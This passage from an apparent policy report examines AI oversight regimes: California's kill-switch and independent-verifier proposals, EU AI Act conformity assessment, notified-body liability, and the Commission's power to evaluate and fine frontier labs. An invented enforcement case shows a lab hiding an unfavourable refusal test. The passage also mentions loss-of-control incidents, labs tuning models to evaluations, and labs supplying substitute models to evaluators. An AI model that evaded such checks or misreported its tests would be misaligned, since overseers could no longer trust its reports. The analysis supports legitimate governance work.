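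The order also asked officials to work with experts on stronger measures and make recommendations by 16 November. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the ideas were:

- IVOs placed inside frontier labs to conduct regular audits
- independent verification of the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing
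- a wider definition of critical safety incidents, to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

Newsom named four experts on 23 September, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. Hadfield has long argued that governments should license private regulators for AI, an idea close to the IVO model.

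Verifiers inside the labs could fix some of the weaknesses in OpenAI's November agreements, which let OpenAI decide how much its assessors see. If the law required an IVO on site, the state could at least set the minimum access and check the assessor's qualifications. But credentialing IVOs would not determine who picks or pays them, and a lab that could choose among several might choose the least demanding.

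### What has happened since

On 18 November the governor released the recommendations, which go much further than either law, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The governor's three main proposals do not mention placing IVOs inside labs, although testing a model during training would be difficult without close access.

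If the legislature adopted them, labs would need an audit to do business in California, and auditors would judge them against more than their own frameworks. That would remove the main weakness of the Illinois audit. It would also be a striking change for Newsom, who vetoed compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024.

But these are only recommendations. The legislature's new session opens on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could cancel the executive order and its earlier deadlines, in which case the dates in the two laws would apply again.

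### The Carnegie report on SB 53

Six days before the recommendations were due, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims.

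The report identifies early choices that will shape the results for years, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. On verification, it concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. It also says the government should receive enough information about serious incidents, and it calls for a response to recursive self-improvement.

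Under SB 53, the state receives documents and incident reports and can sue, but officials have no right to inspect a lab and no auditor to do it for them. "Trust but verify" therefore seems a generous description of the law as it stands. AB 1405 and SB 813 may eventually supply people who can verify, but neither gives them access to a company that refuses.

The clearest disagreement is with the governor's recommendations, which would have the state set the baseline. SB 53 instead lets companies design their own practices, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present as a way to stay flexible while the evidence is thin. Dean Ball, who sat on the Carnegie report's advisory group, also opposes imposing safety standards now. The Carnegie report takes a middle position, calling SB 53 a first step that later policies should build on.

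Several of its contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the state emergency services office, which receives reports under SB 53. Such moves are common in a small field, and they show how hard it will be to find auditors with no ties to the labs.

### Do early rules raise quality or protect early firms?

There is a good case for setting rules for auditors before requiring audits, as California has done, because it gives auditors time to hire people and develop methods. When the requirement comes first, as in Illinois, companies must find auditors before anyone has decided who is competent. California's ban on auditing one's own work and its duty to report gaps in access will help whenever audits become compulsory.

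The register alone is unlikely to raise audit quality much. It accepts anyone who fills in the forms, and auditors have to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few are available for frontier AI. California does not require audits of frontier labs, so auditors may also have few chances to practise.

The Illinois audits could provide some practice, but California's rules may not apply to them. A lab with one framework for both states would have the same controls checked under both laws, so the Illinois audit would probably meet California's definition of a covered audit. But AB 1405 does not affect audits required by "any other statute" that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". The Illinois duty starts in January 2028, after AB 1405 takes effect in January 2027 but before its registration duty starts in 2029. A court might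 have to decide which date counts, and whether "any other statute" includes another state's law.

Firms involved early have some advantages, because they will help write the tests that later firms must pass. The agency must consider standards that auditors have published, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, told legislators in 2025 that probably only a handful of bodies were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. BABL AI, an existing audit firm, supported AB 1405 the same year (Werner 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). Their involvement doesn't show that the rules are bad, since people who do this work know what it needs.

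Fees could also keep small auditors out. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported a Government Operations Agency estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The signed law lets the agency charge annual fees up to its reasonable costs. If it recovered $5 million from 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000. With 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small nonprofit might not. The agency could charge less, and the signed law may cost less to run than the earlier version.

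Credit ratings show how official recognition can entrench a few firms. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognise certain rating agencies, starting with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and its rules made their ratings valuable to banks and brokers. The commission had no published criteria for new entrants, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only those three. Congress created a formal application process in 2006, but the same three still issue the great majority of ratings.

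California has avoided part of this mistake, because its agency must publish the criteria for IVOs and review them regularly. AB 1405's open register is unlikely to shut many firms out unless the fees are high. The greater risk is that the first few IVOs become the obvious choice if the legislature makes verification compulsory. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which discussed the 2025 draft, warned lawmakers not to settle too early who certifies that companies are acting in good faith. Under that draft, a certifier's status would have expired after three years unless it reapplied. The signed law sets no expiry date, but the agency could probably add one when it writes its criteria.

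## Conformity assessment of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment before anyone can sell an AI system that it classes as high-risk. For most uses on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, the company that develops the system (the "provider") does the assessment itself, without an outside inspection.

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and recognising people's faces. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party assessment.

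The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

### The path through Article 43

Article 43 of the Act determines who assesses a system. A provider can work through it in three steps.

1. Does one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's own procedure, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Since the Omnibus, this is clearly the route even if the system also appears in Annex III.
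2. If not, does the system identify people remotely from their biometric data, sort them into categories by it, or use it to read their emotions? If it does none of these, the provider assesses itself.
3. If it does, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has approved for this purpose, or substitute specifications from the Commission? If so, it can choose between assessing itself and using a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

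Suppose a Dutch company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. No product law covers the tool and it uses no biometric data, so the company follows the internal control procedure. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, that its technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then declares conformity "on its sole responsibility" (Annex VI, reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*) and registers the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to review the tool before it is sold, although a national authority can later demand the documents and the data.

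Some hiring software does not need a conformity assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a common format performs a narrow procedural task, so its provider can decide that it is not high-risk. The provider must still document that judgement before sale, register the program in the EU database and show its reasoning to national authorities on request. Software that ranks applicants cannot use this exemption because it profiles people.

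Suppose a Danish company sells cameras that compare fans at stadium gates with a list of banned supporters, like those the Danish club Brøndby has used since 2019. Data protection law determines whether a club may use such cameras at all. Under Article 43, the company could assess the cameras itself only if it had fully applied the relevant standards. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so it would need a notified body. According to the European Commission's online copy of Article 43, the company could choose any notified body. But if it sold the cameras to the police, the public authority that supervises police use of such systems would do the assessment.

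Self-assessment is common in EU product law, where the makers of most laptops and many toys declare conformity themselves. Legislators also thought that certifiers had too little experience with AI to check every system in Annex III. But buyers usually notice when a laptop is faulty, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her last. The Commission can move other Annex III systems to notified bodies without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

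### What a notified body checks

Under Annex VII, the notified body would assess the company's quality management system and the technical documentation of the stadium cameras. The quality management system covers matters such as who approves a design change and how the company tests its products. The documentation covers the camera system's purpose, training data, test results and known limits.

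The notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and as far as its task requires, possibly through a remote connection. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking conformity, and must give reasons for its request.

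This gives the notified body more power than the assessors inside OpenAI, who can see more only if the company consents. A provider that refuses to hand over its data does not get a certificate, and without one it cannot legally sell the cameras in the EU. If the training data does not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before it can apply again.

For products, the notified body that already works under the sector's law does the assessment. The Omnibus extended this to the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and let providers combine that system with an existing one, such as the one they run for medical devices. A manufacturer can still assess its own product without a notified body if the sector's law allows this for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, and if it also applies standards covering all of the AI Act's requirements for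 the system. The European Union also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so AI requirements for factory robots will come through machinery law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that Section B already covered cars, aircraft and trains.

### Certificates, CE marks and later changes

A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a system covered by the product legislation in Annex I. The notified body can renew it after a new assessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

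The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the system. The mark can be digital for software. Both the hiring tool and the cameras would carry it, but only the cameras' mark would include the identification number of a notified body. The CE mark on the hiring tool would not mean that an outside body had approved it.

Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Three changes to the stadium cameras show how the rule works:

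- The company retrains the software every month on new images, within limits it described in its original documentation. It needs no new assessment.
- A supermarket chain wants the cameras to recognise suspected shoplifters, and the company adapts them. The intended purpose has changed, so the company needs a new assessment.
- An unplanned update helps the cameras to recognise people in the rain but makes them worse at recognising women. Compliance is in doubt, so the company probably needs a new assessment.

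A provider therefore has a reason to describe its planned changes broadly. A notified body can object to a description that would permit almost any change, but for the hiring tool, nobody outside the company would review the description before sale.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into instructions that engineers can follow. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

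In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that manufacturers who follow a standard are "automatically deemed compliant". An authority can still rebut this presumption by showing that the provider did not actually follow the standard or that the standard is flawed. It can also restrict a system that complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous. In practice, the authority has to prove its case against a provider who follows a standard, while a provider who follows none has to explain how its own method meets the requirements.

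The public can also examine the standards. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell.

So far the Commission seems to have cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A hiring company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to have suitable procedures for testing its tool, but the presumption doesn't cover whether the tool would pass the tests.

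To assess the stadium cameras itself, the Danish company needs standards for the requirements on the system, such as risk management, data, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is not one of these requirements, so it does not make self-assessment possible.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published AI standards from the joint CEN-CENELEC committee and 35 in development. The drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity all went out for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. If the Commission took three months to cite the logging standard, as it did with EN 18286, providers would have about three months to apply it before December 2027. They may have less time, because the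 logging draft went out for comment more than 15 months late.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the comment round is positive. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that any comments will then be addressed in the next version. A provider could therefore gain a presumption of conformity from a standard with a weakness already raised in the comments.

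### From "appropriate" accuracy to a pass mark

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the Act does not specify which measure to use or set a minimum figure.

Suppose 40,000 fans arrive at a stadium, ten of whom are on the banned list. The cameras catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in a thousand of the others, which makes about 40 false alarms. The company can truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the system was right about all but 41 of the 40,000 fans, but 40 of its 49 alerts, or 82%, were wrong. Whether that is appropriate depends on what happens after an alert. A steward who checks a photo and lets the fan in does much less harm than one who calls the police.

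To turn "appropriate" into a test, someone has to choose the measure, the pass mark, the test subjects and the number of trials. For example, a rule could require 95% confidence that the cameras wrongly flag fewer than one fan in a thousand. By the rule of three, the company could show this by testing 3,000 people with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it would need about 4,700. If the rule applied separately to eight groups defined by age, sex and skin colour, the company would need at least 24,000 people. A company with a small budget would prefer to report one average, which could hide a high error rate for one of the groups.

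For the hiring tool, even the right answer is unclear. The employer learns how well its hires do the job, but never how the rejected applicants would have done. The company could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but a tool that copied the recruiters' prejudices would score well. Standard-writers could settle which figures a company must report, but would find it harder to set one pass mark for jobs as different as nursing and sales.

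The robustness requirement is just as open-ended, because the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and engineers can almost always make a system a little more resilient. The cybersecurity draft may come closest to a usable test. According to iTeh, it offers objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal, but those criteria can be applied only once someone has set the goal.

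Where no standard exists, the notified body sets the pass mark itself, so two bodies could set different ones for the same cameras. Because providers can choose their notified body, the more lenient one might attract more customers. National authorities could limit this by comparing the bodies' certificates, but few authorities are ready to do so.

### Too few assessors, and a fixed date

Member states have probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act, though the exact number is unclear. The European Union gave slow progress on national conformity assessment as one reason for the delay. Authorities need a list of codes to specify which kinds of AI a notified body can assess, and the EU did not publish it until July. To certify emotion-reading software built on a generative model, a body would need one code for emotion recognition and another for generative AI.

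National governments are late too. Sixteen member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities, according to a Politico report relayed by the news site 72news.ru in *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Six had still chosen none by November 2026, and ten had taken only preliminary decisions. The German upper house cleared the country's implementing law in July, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies.

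Late standards would worsen the shortage of notified bodies. Without standards, biometric providers cannot assess themselves, and neither can manufacturers whose self-assessment depends on standards, so more of them need a notified body.

For products, the Omnibus lets notified bodies from sectors such as medical devices assess AI under their existing designation if the designation process already assessed their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the product rules start. The regulation's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, until January 2028, but the binding text sets a deadline only for the application. A body whose application is still pending in August 2028 could therefore face a dispute over whether its certificates are valid.

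Companies cannot count on another delay, because legislators chose fixed dates and did not link them to the publication of standards, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. But systems already on sale before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the Dutch company sells its first hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling that version for years without an assessment. The main exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

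### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many AI companies advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that the firm Schellman had certified it. An accredited certificate means that an outside body found a working management system within a stated scope, in which the company has a policy on AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and impacts, carries out internal audits and follows up on problems. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check every year.

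An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular model is safe or accurate. The company sets the scope, which may leave out some products or offices. It also selects controls after assessing its own risks, and gives reasons for those it omits. A certified hiring company would have a procedure for testing for bias, but the certifier would not normally repeat the test. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal.

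An enforcer can use a company's certificate as evidence against it. If the certified procedure required a bias test before each release and the company skipped one, the certificate would help show that the company knew what it was supposed to do. The certificate is a weak defence, since a company can follow careful procedures and still make a bad product.

### What the breast-implant cases say about liability

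Injured people may sue a notified body that misses a fault. The leading example involves TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

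Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had not examined its business records or tested its implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court also found that notified bodies are meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a patient can claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later.

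National courts later gave different answers about the same factory. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court ruled, in a health insurer's case, that a notified body that negligently breaks the certification rules can owe damages, and sent the case back for a new hearing. In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018. The Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The French courts considered PIP's raw material purchases, which showed it had bought far too little approved gel for the implants it was making.

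These cases suggest that a notified body risks liability mainly when it ignores a warning sign. Its liability for a well-hidden fraud is much less certain. If stadium stewards complained that the cameras kept stopping the same innocent fans, and the notified body renewed the certificate without asking why, the fans would have a fairly strong argument. Without such complaints, they would have to show that an ordinary audit should have found the problem. The notified body's access to data makes that easier to show than it was for Schmitt, because a body that could have tested the cameras separately for each group may have to explain why it didn't.

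The AI Act does not itself give injured people a right to sue. It requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability, and lets authorities fine them for breaching their own duties. After the PIP scandal, the EU changed its medical device law to require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but the AI Act requires only periodic audits.

### When a frontier model enters the regime

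The EU AI Act sets separate duties for frontier models, which are not high-risk systems in themselves. Conformity assessment applies when someone builds a system on a frontier model for a use listed in Annex III or a product covered by Annex I. If a Dutch company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, the Dutch company is the tool's provider and has to do the assessment.

That is difficult for a company that has never seen the model's training data. The Act therefore requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The duty also covers labs that release their models under a free licence, although signing an agreement with everyone who downloads a model seems impractical.

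An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the tool's provider. The lab that made the chatbot must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the employer access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the chatbot is not to be turned into a high-risk system. Many labs will probably add this exclusion to their terms. The employer would then still have to assess the tool but would have no right to the lab's help.

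A notified body would face the same obstacle. It is entitled to full access to training data, but a lab that is not applying for the certificate may refuse to share its data. The agreement between lab and provider would therefore need to cover the notified body as well. A careful provider would also insist on a fixed version of the model in that agreement, because the lab could otherwise replace the model behind the hiring tool without telling the provider first. Unless the provider had planned for the change in its assessment, the new model could amount to a substantial modification.

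A lab may also sell a high-risk system built on its own model, such as software that reads customers' emotions from their voices on support calls. The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise this software. Because the software is biometric, it would need an outside assessment unless the lab had fully applied the standards. The Commission would be responsible for that assessment and would entrust it to a notified body, which the lab would pay directly. Other biometric providers can choose their own assessor, but the lab apparently could not. The Commission could take the work away from a notified body that did it badly.

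## How the European Commission can evaluate and fine model providers

The European Union does not require approval before a frontier model goes on sale. The lab assesses its own model and can release it the same day, whereas a stadium camera may need certification from a notified body. Outside checks, if any, come after release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand a lab's documents, test its models and fine it. Neither California nor Illinois gives its officials a comparable right to run their own tests.

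### What Article 55 requires

The EU AI Act has a category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs there, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
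- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including risks that come from developing the model
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not set a pass mark or mention outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in November that the Act required using external experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This was a simplification, because the Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate", and the firm commitment is in a voluntary Code of Practice.

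Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have more time to bring it into compliance, generally until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor.

### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Until harmonised standards for models exist, a company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate.

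In the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. METR had half that time to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September, though Anthropic may count other tests towards its commitment. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to the tests.

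A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks the company has already assessed and accepted. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify, but the company makes the comparison itself.

The second exception applies when the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because few people do this work, the exception could apply quite often. A company that offers three days of API access and insists on a veto over the report might find no evaluator willing to accept, so the Commission would need to ask what terms the company offered.

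*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft has also signed, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and the first list, from August 2025, included no large Chinese developer. The Commission can still investigate signatories, but it has said that it will trust them more, and that other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

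### An imagined case

Suppose the invented lab that claims a 97% refusal rate in biology signs the Code and releases its model in the EU in February 2027. The lab has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. In April, a German newspaper reports that the model gives dangerous answers if the user works up to them over a long conversation.

The AI Office would probably start by talking with the lab. The European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and says the Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. If the lab gave vague replies, the Office could then send a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Office wants, set a deadline and warn that incorrect, incomplete or misleading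 answers can lead to a fine.

The Office asks for every biology test since January. The lab sends the test with the 97% result but leaves out another, on which the model refused only 80% of requests. An employee reports the omission through the Office's whistleblower tool.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.

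*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission can evaluate models. The Commission must issue a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline for providing it. It can ask for an API, the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. It can demand all the access the provider's employees have, and more. The provider must remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, such as a low cap on the number of requests. If necessary, the Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

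| | Outside assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Experts appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | OpenAI | The Commission |
| Employee-level access | Promised in September, not given to Transluce | Can be required |
| Unreleased models | Some | Doubtful, because the Act exempts research before sale |
| Confidential material | OpenAI can ask for it to be removed from the report | The Commission decides what it may disclose, and the lab can object |
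| If the lab refuses access | The assessor can tell readers | The Commission can fine the lab |

The access the Commission requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A lab could reasonably object to handing over its model's weights if the Commission only wanted to count refusals, but not if the Commission's experts suspected that the lab had given them a substitute model.

The experts send 300 single requests and the model refuses 234, or 78%. In 200 long conversations, it refuses 104 times, or 52%. They also find that one large customer has a version without the biology filter.

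**Interim measures.** If these results pointed to an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission could act before opening formal proceedings, and could keep the model off the market. It would only need to find that, on first examination, the lab seemed to have broken the Act. The lab might reply that Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, do not mention interim measures, and that an implementing regulation cannot create a new power. The Commission could cite a 1980 case about the supply of Hasselblad cameras, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation in force did not expressly allow them.

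Under Article 93, the Commission can require mitigation if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A worrying report from a contractor hired by the lab does not meet this condition, because the concern must come from the Commission's own evaluation. The Commission can also ask a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Before that, the AI Office can discuss remedies with the lab. Suppose the lab offers to filter every version and to have outsiders test long conversations before each release. The Commission could make those promises legally binding and close the case, as it often does in competition cases. It could reopen the case if the lab broke its promises or had supplied misleading information. Such a settlement could be the quickest way to a compulsory audit of a frontier lab in Europe, because the Commission could insist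 that it include regular outside checks. In the imagined case, the lab refuses to change the large customer's version and the talks fail.

The Commission opens proceedings and sends the lab its preliminary findings. It has provisionally concluded that the lab's tests fell short of the state of the art because they left out long conversations, and that the lab answered the information request incompletely. The lab has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask for an extension. Three weeks is enough to repeat a refusal test but might not be enough to challenge a complicated finding about deception.

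The lab can now see the documents cited in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the lab must name in advance, can normally read the rest of the file unredacted but may not share it with the lab. Neither the lab nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

The lab's outside expert reads the 300 requests and shows that 40 of the 66 the model answered were harmless. Without them, the model refused 234 of 260, or 90%. The Commission accepts the correction, but the refusal rate is still well below the 97% the lab advertised. The correction does not affect the finding about long conversations.

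Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this lab the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, although fines must also be proportionate.

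Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% or €7.5 million, for failures to provide information or access. This seems to be a mistake. Article 101 sets one maximum for all the violations it lists, including these, and the lower figures come from Article 99, which covers giving misleading information to notified bodies and national authorities. For the invented lab, Christoph's figures would cut the maximum for hiding the second test from €600 million to €200 million.

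To fine the lab, the Commission has to show that it acted intentionally or negligently, which the omitted test makes fairly easy. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the lab made under the Code. The lab can appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

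### Who is independent enough to evaluate

The Act requires the Commission's experts to be independent of every AI provider. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, its regulation requires it to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has done evaluations for the Commission before. It must also consider whether the expert has had a contract with the provider under investigation, "or any other provider", over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

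None of these factors automatically excludes anyone, but the last one applies to nearly every organisation that has recently tested frontier models. It covers both paid and unpaid contracts, so Transluce's unpaid pilot at OpenAI would count. METR's study of Anthropic would count against METR in an evaluation of Google.

If Apollo Research finished its work at OpenAI in mid-March 2027 and signed no further contracts with any lab, the 12 months would run until mid-March 2028, though the Commission can look back further than that. An evaluator funded by philanthropy could perhaps afford to turn down lab work for a year, but its staff would lose touch with the newest models.

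The two sets of European rules also work against each other. The Code requires labs to look for qualified outside evaluators, and every evaluator who agrees will need a contract. The better labs follow the Code, the fewer experienced evaluators remain without recent ties to a provider. Enforcement proceedings reduce that number further, because a lab under investigation needs to hire technical experts to read the file.

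A lab could even exploit the rule by signing small contracts with all the best evaluators, much as some spouses in American divorces consult every leading lawyer in town so that none of them can act for the other. The wording lets the Commission get around this by deciding that, for example, a two-day contract hardly matters. However, a lab can submit reasoned objections to the experts the Commission appoints, and the Commission can dismiss an expert if the objections clearly prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. A lab could also cite an expert's past work for its competitors when appealing a fine.

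The Commission can find experts through an open call or ordinary public procurement, or directly appoint experts from its Scientific Panel. It appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for two years. The Commission says most of them work in academia. Their fields include model evaluation, cyber risk and the measurement of computing power. Members include Miles Brundage, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research.

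Members serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission must already have judged them independent enough to advise it. That does not settle whether Wijk, for example, could evaluate OpenAI while METR is working there. He knows more about the July attack than almost anyone outside the company, and the Commission would lose that knowledge if it excluded him. If he took part, OpenAI could question whether he should judge events on which he had already published conclusions.

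The Commission should look at what each contract allowed the lab to do. A lab that could block conclusions, as OpenAI could in METR's test of Sol, had far more influence than one that only supplied computing power under published terms. The Commission could also pair an experienced evaluator with academics who have no ties to the lab, and publish its reasons. In the longer run, it needs evaluators on its own staff. The unit responsible for these models is small, and the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

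### What the panel can set in motion

The panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can respond by requesting documents, evaluating the model or demanding measures. An alert needs a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so 31 votes would be enough if all 60 members voted. With the agreement of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider.

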